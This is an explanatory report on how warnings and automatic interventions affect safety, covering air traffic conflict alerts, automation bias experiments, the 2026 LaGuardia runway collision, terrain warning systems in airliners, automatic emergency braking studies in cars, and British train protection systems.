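A graded alert can keep the low threshold but make most of its signals less intrusive. Likelihood alerts do this by showing the estimated probability of a problem. Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested them in 1988 and found that the alerts improved people's performance on the monitored task when their other task was difficult.

Wickens and Colcombe did not find this benefit. Their pilots sometimes used a system with an additional "maybe" alert, shown in amber or spoken as "traffic, traffic". They were no more accurate overall with this alert. In the experiment with the higher threshold, they steered slightly worse with it, and in the other experiment, the visual form slowed them down when steering was difficult. The "maybe" alert also didn't seem to reduce the disruption from more frequent false alerts.

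The design of the "maybe" alert may be partly responsible. It appeared only when an aircraft would pass 3 or 4 miles away, and pilots had to decide whether the aircraft would come within the 3-mile limit. They had to judge the hardest cases without advice while busy steering. A "maybe" alert could work better for a controller who has a minute to watch the situation develop.

Grading by urgency asks for less interpretation. Allendoerfer and colleagues propose three levels for conflict alerts:

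- With a long time left, "CA" flashes slowly in red, without a sound.
- With a short time left, all the text beside the aircraft turns red and flashes slowly, with a slow, low tone.
- When loss of separation is imminent, the text flashes fast, with a fast, high tone.

They cite experiments in which graded alerts improved performance and trust and reduced distraction, but they had not tested this design on controllers. The boundaries between the levels also matter. If ordinary traffic at a busy airport often reaches the top level, controllers will soon be hearing frequent needless alerts again, with a more annoying sound.

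The NTSB recommends that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect severity, and expects this to reduce controllers' mental effort and probably speed up their response to the most critical ones. An FAA manager testified that software improvements could already give each of the three algorithms its own colour or sound. This would be a quick improvement, but it would only show controllers which algorithm had set off the alert, and two conflicts found by the same algorithm could still differ greatly in how much time was left. Time remaining and predicted distance would be more useful.

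Correcting bad settings and using better data on intended paths are the remedies with the strongest case, because they can remove false alerts without adding missed ones. Urgency coding is also promising and would address the problem at Washington more directly than likelihood alerts would. Raising the threshold is harder to justify until researchers know how much false alerts reduce responses to true ones.

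### What would settle the dispute

Researchers need to change the false-alert rate within a facility and see whether its controllers respond differently to true alerts. The FAA could introduce a better-filtered conflict alert at a few dozen facilities in random order, while the old software kept running silently everywhere. Researchers could then use the logs to find comparable conflicts before and after the change, including any that the new version missed.

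The main measure should be the response to true alerts that the controller has not yet acted on. Researchers would need voice recordings as well as radar tracks to count advisories and check whether the controller had already spoken. They should also measure delays and mistakes in other work, where the laboratory experiments found much of the harm.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the response rate from 95% to 90%, researchers would need, under each condition, about 435 true alerts that came before the controller had acted. The 2009 field study probably had about 90. If controllers still act before the alert in two-thirds of true conflicts, each condition would need about 1,300 true alerts in total. A simulator could supply them faster, but controllers there expect something to go wrong. They would have to work with the same alert for weeks, with very few real conflicts, before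 researchers could tell whether they had stopped believing it.

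## Do people keep watching when the alert system is silent?

An alert system that works well is silent nearly all the time, and operators who rely on that silence may not be looking when the system misses something.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this problem grows as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to check that the automation works and take over when it doesn't.

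Taking over is hard because something has already gone wrong. The operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice, and may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time.

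Experiments on vigilance suggest that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarms stopped working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Staging computer failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the computer. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or having them practise in a simulator if that was impractical. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they get the least experience of dealing with problems.

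This argument applies only partly to alerts. A controller who has a conflict alert still directs every aircraft, and so keeps the practice that a plant operator loses. Bainbridge also thought that people working by hand notice abnormal changes in the things they look at to do the job, but may be poor at noticing them elsewhere. If so, a controller would be likely to spot a problem with an aircraft they are turning, and more likely to depend on the alert for an aircraft that needs no instructions.

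### Six silent events in a hundred

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that measured what people miss when an aid is silent. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

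There were 100 events. The aid said nothing about six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 silent events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct, of the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved students' performance overall but made them much worse at noticing the events it missed. Their scores rose by about 13 percentage points on ordinary events and fell by about 38 on events the aid missed. If those rates held and the aid never gave a wrong instruction, it would help more than it hurt as long as it missed fewer than about a quarter of events. This estimate is rough because any response to an event the aid missed counted as noticing it, while ordinary events required the correct response. It also treats all events as equally serious. A collision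 warning that fails mostly in the most dangerous situations could do more harm than its average suggests.

The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more of the events it did not flag. Students also showed automation bias, following the aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time even though the correct reading was on the screen.

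A second experiment tested ways to prevent these errors with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of six silent events. Working in pairs made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's output or putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't help them notice silent events, probably because silent events don't give people something to check at a particular moment, as wrong instructions do.

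Professional pilots show automation bias too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

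The student experiments are weaker evidence about how much people miss at work. Events came about every 40 seconds, and missing one had no consequences. The students also met six silent failures in little more than an hour, whereas a controller may work for years before an alert misses a real conflict. The students could have missed more than people at work would because they didn't care enough, or less because the aid's failures kept reminding them to check.

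### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. They expected more automation to help people while it worked but leave them worse off when it failed, and called this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

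For each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and by result, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs of designs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is +1 if every step towards more automation improves the result and −1 if every step makes it worse. The average was +0.51 for the main task while the automation worked, −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness (how well people know what is going on). Tau measures how consistent the pattern was, not how large the effects were, so a statistically significant delay of half a second counts the same as one of half a minute.

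Six experiments compared automation that only analysed the situation with automation that also chose an action, which is roughly the difference between informing and commanding. The pattern was stronger in these experiments, with averages of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second average comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not test people after a breakdown.

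Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of the four tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator with different amounts of computer support.

 

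*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that crews' situation awareness rose with more automation and that failures did not become harder to handle.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested how crews cope with losing their computer support, because the support kept working when a valve in the plant failed. The awareness measure covered which readings were important but not their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues also conceded that their own analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

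The point about the valve matters most for alerts, because an experiment in which the aid keeps working can't show whether crews would notice something the aid had missed. The 2014 analysis doesn't test this directly either, since people who have to take over after a breakdown have some sign that the automation has stopped. Evidence from cars doesn't resolve the matter, as *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with drivers looking away from the road much more in some studies.

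### No alert at LaGuardia

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express CRJ900 landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital. The account in NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) may change, because the board still labels the information on its case page as preliminary and a final report could take until March 2028.

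Seven vehicles, led by the fire truck "Truck 1", were responding to an emergency at a terminal. The times below are from the NTSB, except for the first order to stop, which is from a summary of the cockpit recording in AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 137 | The controller clears the jet to land |
| 33 | Red lights come on where the taxiway meets the runway, while the truck is waiting about 460 feet away |
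| 20 | The controller clears the vehicles to cross, with the jet about 130 feet above the ground |
| 17 | The truck's crew repeat the clearance and start moving |
| 9 | The controller tells the truck to stop |
| 7 | The jet's main wheels touch down, and the truck is already past the holding line at 24 mph |
| 4 | The controller tells the truck to stop again |
| 3 | The red lights go out |
| 2 | The truck enters the runway |

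LaGuardia's tower had ASDE-X, which combines radar with signals from transponders to show traffic on the ground and alert controllers to runway conflicts. It gave no alert. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so the system could locate them only by radar. They were close together, and their radar targets kept merging and separating. ASDE-X could not establish reliable tracks, displayed two targets instead of seven, and did not predict a conflict with the jet.

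The NTSB has not established that the controllers were depending on ASDE-X. The one who cleared the truck noticed the conflict about 11 seconds later, apparently without help from any alert. That controller was also handling two radio frequencies because a colleague was coordinating the emergency. *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early* (Funk, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said two other controllers had left the tower about an hour early that night. The NTSB says the two on duty matched the standard night schedule, and its preliminary report does not establish whether staffing contributed to the accident. Homendy warned against blaming the accident on distraction.

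The red runway status lights at LaGuardia did work. Twenty US airports have these lights, which warn pilots and drivers without going through a controller. ASDE-X switches them on when an aircraft is about to land or take off. They worked because they depend on tracking only the jet, while the controllers' alert depended on tracking the truck as well.

The lights had been on for 13 seconds when the controller cleared the truck to cross. The crew had a controller's clearance that conflicted with an automated warning, much as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen. The preliminary report does not establish whether they noticed the lights. The lights at each crossing are designed to go out 2 to 3 seconds before a landing aircraft reaches it, presumably so that waiting traffic can move off promptly. An unlit crossing can therefore mean either that no aircraft is coming or that one is about to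 pass.

### Showing that the system cannot track something

Silence is reassuring only if the system would have given an alert if there were danger. For the system in the earlier example, which catches 99% of dangers, silence lowers the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 99,000. If the system can't track one of the vehicles involved, it will be silent whatever happens, so the chance stays at 1 in 1,000, and the controller can't tell the two cases apart from the silence alone.

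Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Slides hosted by NASA similarly recommend transparency to reduce the problems people face when automation fails. ASDE-X did not fail obviously at LaGuardia, because it kept displaying other traffic normally. A controller could have worked out that something was wrong only by noticing that the display showed two targets for seven vehicles.

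One remedy would be to shade the part of the display where the system can't be relied on to give an alert, so the controller would know to look out of the window before clearing anyone to cross there. But radar targets may merge often where vehicles gather, and controllers could learn to ignore shading that appears so frequently. Shading only places close to an active runway, and only when an aircraft is approaching, would reduce that problem.

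Designers could instead make the system more cautious by having it treat merged targets as one large object and alert operators if that object moves onto the runway. That probably would not have worked here, since AIN reports that neither radar target appeared to cross onto the runway. The original MCAS failed in the opposite way, by acting on bad data, but in both cases the operators got no clear signal that the data were bad.

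Putting transponders on the vehicles would deal with the cause. Transponders will also matter at airports without ASDE-X. The FAA had installed 100 of a planned 220 simpler surface surveillance systems by September 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push*). These systems use ADS-B data (AirPro News, 2026, *FAA Activates 100th Surface Awareness Initiative System*), so a truck that doesn't broadcast its position could be missing from the controller's display.

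### Who should receive the alert

An ASDE-X alert goes to the controller, who then has to reach a driver or pilot by radio. That step failed at LaGuardia. A firefighter in Truck 1 remembered hearing "stop stop stop" without knowing who it was for. He understood only when he heard the truck's name, and then noticed they were already on the runway.

The crew would have known that an alert in the truck was for them. The truck had a tablet that showed nearby traffic and could give an alert when the truck approached a runway, but it could not detect an impending collision. An alert at every runway is a nuisance to a crew with permission to cross.

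The truck also had more time to respond than the jet. Seven seconds before impact, it was roughly 200 feet from the runway. If the driver had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at half the acceleration of gravity, the truck would have stopped in about 90 feet. The jet had just touched down 1,450 feet from the crossing, and it slowed only from 128 to 90 knots before the collision. Four seconds before impact, the truck was doing 29 mph and would have needed about 120 feet to stop, which was about all it had left. After that, an order to stop could have left it standing in the jet's path.

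Pilots could make better use of an earlier alert. When the controller cleared the truck, the jet was still in the air and its crew could probably have climbed away. Honeywell's SURF-A system, which is meant to help in such cases, gives a spoken alert in the pilots' headsets and shows "Traffic on runway" on their displays (Daleo, *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*, 2026). Boeing is also developing a cockpit alert for runway conflicts, with a more autonomous system to follow (AeroSillage, *Incursions de piste*, 2026). Both companies' systems need the other vehicle's position and have to predict whether it will stop, since an alert that waits until a truck is on the runway would come too late, and one that sounds for every truck approaching the holding line would interrupt many normal landings.

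In October 2026, Phoenix's aviation department announced plans to study SURF-A in ground vehicles, which would be the first such use in the world. There are no results yet. The study should measure how often the alert sounds when a driver has permission to cross and no aircraft is near, and how quickly drivers stop when they should.

The US Senate is considering a bill on the same problem, the Runway SAFE-T Act. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety* (Walsh, 2026) reported in August that the bill would direct the FAA to review vehicle operations, training and technology. The bill, which cleared the Commerce Committee in September, also aims to bring surface safety technology to more airports and make existing FAA money available for it, according to *Bipartisan Airport Runway Safety Bill Clears Senate Committee* (Daleo, 2026). Severe runway incursions, in which an aircraft,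 vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be, rose 44% in 2025.

### Measuring the first silence

To measure how much an alert system's silence makes people depend on it, researchers need to test trained operators on the first danger that a familiar system misses. After that, the operators know the system can fail and may start checking more carefully. Each person therefore provides only one really useful result, so the experiment needs many participants. Suppose controllers without an alert notice 97% of conflicts. Researchers would need about 195 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90% among controllers whose alert stays silent.

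Eye tracking would provide more data from fewer people, because it doesn't require the alert to fail. Researchers could record how often controllers look at each part of the runway and the display, from several weeks before they get a new alert until several months afterwards, and compare them with a similar group who don't get it. If controllers with the alert gradually look less often at the places it covers, they are becoming dependent on it. Controllers can look at a conflict without noticing it, so each should also be tested at the end on one simulated conflict that the alert misses.

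A third group of controllers could use the same alert, with shading wherever the system can't track traffic reliably. If they look more often at the shaded areas and catch more of the missed conflicts, the shading is worth the extra clutter. If they ignore it, airports would do better to spend the money on transponders and in-vehicle alerts.

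## Have warnings or automatic interventions prevented more accidents?

Most of the experiments described so far measured steps towards preventing an accident, such as hearing a tone or noticing a failure. Accident records count the accidents themselves, among people who have used a system for years. But researchers can't observe the accidents that would have happened without the system, so they estimate them from earlier years or from vehicles that lack it. With either method, they may credit the system with improvements that had other causes.

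### Terrain warnings in airliners

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early in cloud and hit a mountain west of Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system (GPWS). AOPA's *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age* describes the crash as the latest in a long string of similar accidents. In all of them, a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground without realising it was there.

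The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) relies on a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground directly below the aircraft. If the aircraft's height above the ground is falling dangerously fast, the crew hears an automated voice warning to pull up. The system has no information about the ground ahead.

In a hypothetical example, an airliner flies level at 250 knots, 2,000 feet above a flat valley, toward a mountainside that rises 1 foot for every 3 feet forward. Its height reading stays at 2,000 feet until it reaches the foot of the slope, 6,000 feet and about 14 seconds from impact. The computer uses part of that time to detect that the height is falling, which leaves the rest for the crew to react and the aircraft to climb. If the mountainside were a vertical cliff, the reading would not change before impact, so there would be no warning.

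The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which airlines began fitting in the late 1990s, keeps the older functions and adds a database of terrain and obstacles. Flying magazine explains that the system compares this database with the aircraft's position, speed, direction and altitude. It can typically give a caution about a minute before impact and an order to pull up about 30 seconds before. Since GPWS already gave the same order, the change from GPWS to TAWS mainly tests the effect of earlier warnings.

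The early results for GPWS were mixed. Wiener and Curry credited it with a dramatic fall in accidents where aircraft flew into the ground. But the UK's CAA later found that these were still the largest single category of accident, with more than 2,000 deaths, despite hopes that GPWS would reduce them. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reported that no US-registered aircraft with TAWS had yet had such an accident.

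A record of zero accidents is stronger evidence when it covers more flights. After n flights without an accident, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n per flight, with 95% confidence. Suppose the equipped aircraft had made 30 million flights. If the earlier rate was one accident in 5 million flights, they would be expected to have had six accidents, and the chance of having none by luck would be about 0.25%. If the earlier rate was one in 20 million, that chance would be about 22%.

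The record ended in August 2013, when a UPS Airbus A300 with TAWS hit a hillside short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. Terrain warnings give less protection close to an airport, where aircraft must fly near the ground to land.

### Correct warnings that crews dismissed

An Avianca Boeing 747 was approaching Madrid in November 1983 when its ground proximity warning system (GPWS) sounded. The captain acknowledged the warning but the crew did not climb, and 181 people died. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia received a warning from its terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) 38 seconds before it hit a mountain. The captain switched the warnings off, apparently because he thought the database was wrong, and all 45 people on board died. Indonesia's investigators calculated that the crew could have avoided the mountain by acting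 within 24 seconds of the first warning.

The crew of American Airlines Flight 965 responded at once when their GPWS sounded near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, but they had only about 12 seconds and left the speed brakes extended, which weakened the climb. The crash killed 159 people. TAWS could have given that crew more time, but the Superjet's crew did not use the time they had, though it was enough. An automatic pull-up might have saved them, as Auto GCAS has saved fighter pilots, but airliners have no such system.

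FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* describes a Philippine Airlines Airbus A330 that missed a hill on Guam by a few metres after a GPWS warning in December 2002.

The same article reports that accidents fell in North America and western Europe, where TAWS was compulsory, and stagnated elsewhere. Don Bateman, the engineer who led the development of both systems, attributed part of the improvement to TAWS. The comparison is rough because those regions also tended to have better radar coverage, landing aids and training, which may explain some of the improvement. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* credits electronic displays and better navigation as well as the warnings. FlightGlobal adds training in crew teamwork and the routine analysis of flight data.

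*Did Technology Improve Safety?* found that the situation improved once commercial aircraft had to carry GPWS, but that most accidents of this kind involved general aviation, which the requirement did not fully cover. An overall count would therefore understate the effect on airliners. The evidence that terrain warnings save lives is strong, but it does not support a precise percentage.

### Warning the driver or braking the car

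Forward collision warning uses a camera or radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Automatic emergency braking uses similar measurements to apply the brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

Like Auto GCAS, automatic braking can act later than a warning because it doesn't have to allow for a human response. A car approaching a stationary queue at 30 mph can stop in about 11.5 metres if it brakes at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 0.85 seconds, so an ideal automatic system could wait until 0.85 seconds before impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs the warning at least 2.35 seconds before impact. Many drivers would have braked in the extra time anyway, and for them the warning is a nuisance.

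Before these systems became standard, some buyers chose a collision warning alone, some chose a warning with automatic braking, and some chose neither. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared the crash rates of these three groups across several makes, using police reports from 22 US states. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) repeated the comparison within the same General Motors models, using 4,098 crashes in which the car hit the back of another. Both studies adjusted for drivers and locations.

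| Reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead | Warning alone | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|
| Several makes, all crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Several makes, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| General Motors, all crashes | 17% (95% confidence interval 4–28%) | 43% (25–57%) |
| General Motors, crashes with injuries | 30% (9–46%) | 64% (38–79%) |

In both studies, cars with warning and braking had about a third fewer of these crashes than cars with the warning alone. For General Motors, a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a range of 6% to 51% for this reduction. The range is wide because cars with automatic braking had only 236 of the crashes.

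Some of that difference came from the sensors. The warning-only General Motors cars used a camera that could detect vehicles up to 60 metres away and worked only above 25 mph. The cars with automatic braking had radar that reached about 110 metres, and they could brake even at very low speeds. They also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. People who pay for automatic braking may also drive more carefully in ways the adjustments did not account for.

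Evidence on reversing crashes also favors automatic intervention. Cicchino cites a related study in which parking sensors and a rear camera reduced police-reported reversing crashes in General Motors cars by 42%. With automatic rear braking as well, the reduction was 78%.

Automatic braking can shift some of the danger to the car behind. In the 2017 study, other vehicles rear-ended cars with both a warning and automatic braking 20% more often than cars with neither. They rear-ended cars with only a warning 13% less often than cars with neither, perhaps because drivers who were warned began to slow down earlier and more gently.

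### What newer cars add

The largest recent studies come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked the equipment on 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. It had no mileage figures, so it used cars that another vehicle had hit from behind as a measure of how much each group was on the road:

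reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with braking) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without braking)

The group with automatic braking had 115,248 striking cars and 364,432 struck ones, a ratio of 0.316. The group without it had 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.756. The unadjusted reduction is 58%, but newer cars are more likely to have automatic braking and also crash less for other reasons. After adjusting for model year, drivers, roads and weather, PARTS estimated a 49% reduction (confidence interval 48–50%). The estimated reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

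The method assumes that automatic braking does not change how often a car is hit from behind. If it raised that rate by 20%, as in Cicchino's study, a measured reduction of 49% would mean a true reduction of about 39%. However, NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes a check that used each vehicle's mileage. The check gave a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the crash-only method, so the bias is probably small.

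PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) then estimated the reductions by severity:

| Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The smaller benefit in the worst crashes may reflect their higher speeds. PARTS could not determine whether the systems were switched on. Too few newer cars had only a warning for PARTS to study them separately, so the results are strong evidence for warnings and automatic braking together but don't show how much the braking adds.

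PARTS compared warning with intervention for cars that leave the road. A lane departure warning alone reduced these crashes by 2%, which could be chance (the interval runs from −1% to 5%). A warning plus steering assistance reduced them by 5% (3–8%). The intervals overlap, and both reductions are small. Automatic braking reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by 9% (3–14%), much less than it reduced crashes with other cars. Automatic intervention doesn't guarantee a large benefit if the system detects the danger poorly or acts too weakly.

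PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of crashes into the vehicle ahead among older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. These are associations, but a system that can only brake is obviously less effective on a slippery road.

Reductions in insurance claims are smaller because claims include many other kinds of crash. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), Mazdas with collision warning and automatic braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Those with the largest bundle of features had 39% fewer, but they were also newer and had better versions of automatic braking.

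### The US braking rule

The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes a rule requiring collision warning, automatic braking and pedestrian braking on all new light vehicles by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is not final and is open to public comment.

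Almost all new cars already have automatic braking. IIHS (2026) reported on 2 December that carmakers had met the last target, covering vehicles of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds, in a voluntary pledge to fit it. The dispute is over how well the systems must perform. The rule requires them to operate at up to 90 mph and to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. NHTSA says preliminary tests of 2025 models show that current systems do not do this consistently at high speed or in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false braking.

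The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and says it endangers road users (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A lawsuit against the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The crash studies show that existing systems prevent many crashes, but not how many more the stricter standard would prevent or how much false braking it would cause, so they don't settle how long the delay should be.

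### The button in the train cab

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) combines an alert with an automatic brake that the driver can cancel. A train passes over magnets in the track, usually about 180 metres before a signal. If the signal is green, a bell rings in the cab. Otherwise a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. A yellow and black disc then reminds the driver of the warning.

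AWS sounds the same horn for a yellow signal, which tells the driver to prepare to stop, as for a red one. On a busy line, a driver may pass several yellows in a row and correctly cancel each horn. Pressing the button can become a habit, and once the driver has pressed it, AWS will not stop the train at a red signal. Rail Engineer points out another weakness, which is that a driver who stops at a station between the warning and a red signal may set off again without checking the signal.

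At Southall in September 1997, a high-speed train was running with its Automatic Warning System (AWS) out of use and a more advanced protection system switched off. The train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people and injuring 139.

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with a high-speed train, killing 31 people. This time AWS was working, and RSSB's *Right Track 41* notes that the driver had cancelled three of its alerts before the collision. The signal was hard to see, and drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years.

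### A brake the driver can't cancel

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) works alongside the Automatic Warning System (AWS). When a protected signal is red, transmitters beside it trigger the emergency brake on any train that passes. Braking only at the signal would be too late for a fast train. A train that slows by 1.2 metres per second every second needs about 130 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 300 metres from 60 mph. If the tracks meet 200 metres beyond the signal, only the slower train stops in time.

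A second pair of transmitters before the signal therefore checks the train's speed. The first starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out:

maximum speed = distance between the transmitters ÷ timer setting

With a one-second timer, transmitters 18 metres apart let trains pass at up to about 40 mph. TPWS doesn't brake a train that is slowing properly for a red signal, so drivers have no reason to get into the habit of cancelling it.

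APM's *The Train Protection and Warning System* reports that by 2003 the railway had fitted TPWS to every train and more than 12,000 signals. That year a minister told Parliament that the most serious cases of trains passing red signals had fallen by 70% in 18 months, though not entirely because of TPWS (Hansard (2003)). RailwayPeople's *Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* put the fall at 80% since the programme began. *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy*, from the rail regulator ORR, attributes a 90% reduction in the risk from passed signals to TPWS together with other measures.

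Transport Business' *Reducing the risk* lists better training, monitoring and briefing of drivers among those measures. They can stop drivers from passing red signals, while TPWS mostly limits the danger after a driver has passed one. As an invented example, if the other measures halved the number of passed signals and TPWS removed 80% of the remaining danger, the total reduction would be 90%. The risk figure is also an estimate of how likely each incident was to end in a collision.

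Fatal accidents are a cruder but more direct measure. APM lists four caused by trains passing stop signals between 1989 and 1999. At that rate, Britain would have had about seven more in the next 20 years, but it had none. The 1990s may have been unusually bad, and the railway also improved its signals and trains, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

TPWS isn't fail-safe and does not enforce the maximum speed along the whole line, as Wilson notes in *Taking control*. Its transmitters are silent when the signal is green, so a train cannot distinguish a failed transmitter from a green signal. In March 2015 the crew of a steam-hauled train disabled TPWS, which the minister said drivers could not do, and then passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett. TPWS also can't help much if the wheels slide. At Salisbury in October 2021, a train slid past a red signal on rails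 contaminated by leaves and hit another train.

Even so, ORR concluded that TPWS had reduced the risk so much that installing the more advanced European system purely for train protection was no longer reasonably practicable.

### Why braking is easier to automate

A train protection system can only brake, because the rails fix the train's path. A car can also steer, but braking is usually a reasonable response to an obstacle ahead. An airliner can't stop in the air, so its system has to choose a direction, allow for terrain and other traffic, and avoid a stall. Resolution advisories also have to fit what the other aircraft does.

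Braking helps even when it comes too late to prevent the crash. A car travelling at 50 mph that brakes at 0.8 g for the last second hits at about 32 mph, with 58% less kinetic energy than if it had not braked. But an aircraft that begins to climb a second too late may hit the mountain almost as hard as if it had not climbed at all.

Braking by mistake is also usually less dangerous than a mistaken dive or turn in an aircraft. It can cause a rear-end collision or throw a standing passenger to the floor, but the vehicle normally ends up stationary and the driver can sort out what happened. A mistaken dive or turn creates a new emergency, as the MCAS accidents showed. The success of automatic braking is therefore good evidence for automatic braking on other vehicles that can safely stop, but much weaker evidence for automatic manoeuvres in aircraft.

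### A comparison that isolates the action

The General Motors study came closest to separating the effect of the warning from that of the intervention, but the cars had different sensors and buyers had chosen which car to get. A better trial would use identical cars and keep automatic braking in all of them, since withholding it from some drivers would now be hard to justify. A carmaker could use a software update to randomly assign cars to warn earlier, warn later, or brake without a separate warning.

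For an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in crashes between two of these groups, researchers would need about 2,800 crashes. At the crash rate of the General Motors cars with automatic braking, that means about a million car-years, or 500,000 cars for two years. A large manufacturer could run a study of this size. The cars should also record when each driver braked and when the automatic system would have had to act. Researchers could then estimate how many crashes drivers' responses to warnings would have prevented without automatic braking.

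Old records may already contain useful evidence about TPWS. The railway fitted it over several years, so researchers could compare signals that had it with similar signals that did not yet have it in the same months. Better driver training would have affected both groups, so it should not explain a difference between them. Researchers should measure how often a train that passed a red signal reached the point where it could hit another train. If engineers fitted TPWS first at the signals with the worst records, researchers would have to match signals by their earlier records, because some of the worst would have improved by chance anyway.

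## Does machine learning make alerts more useful?

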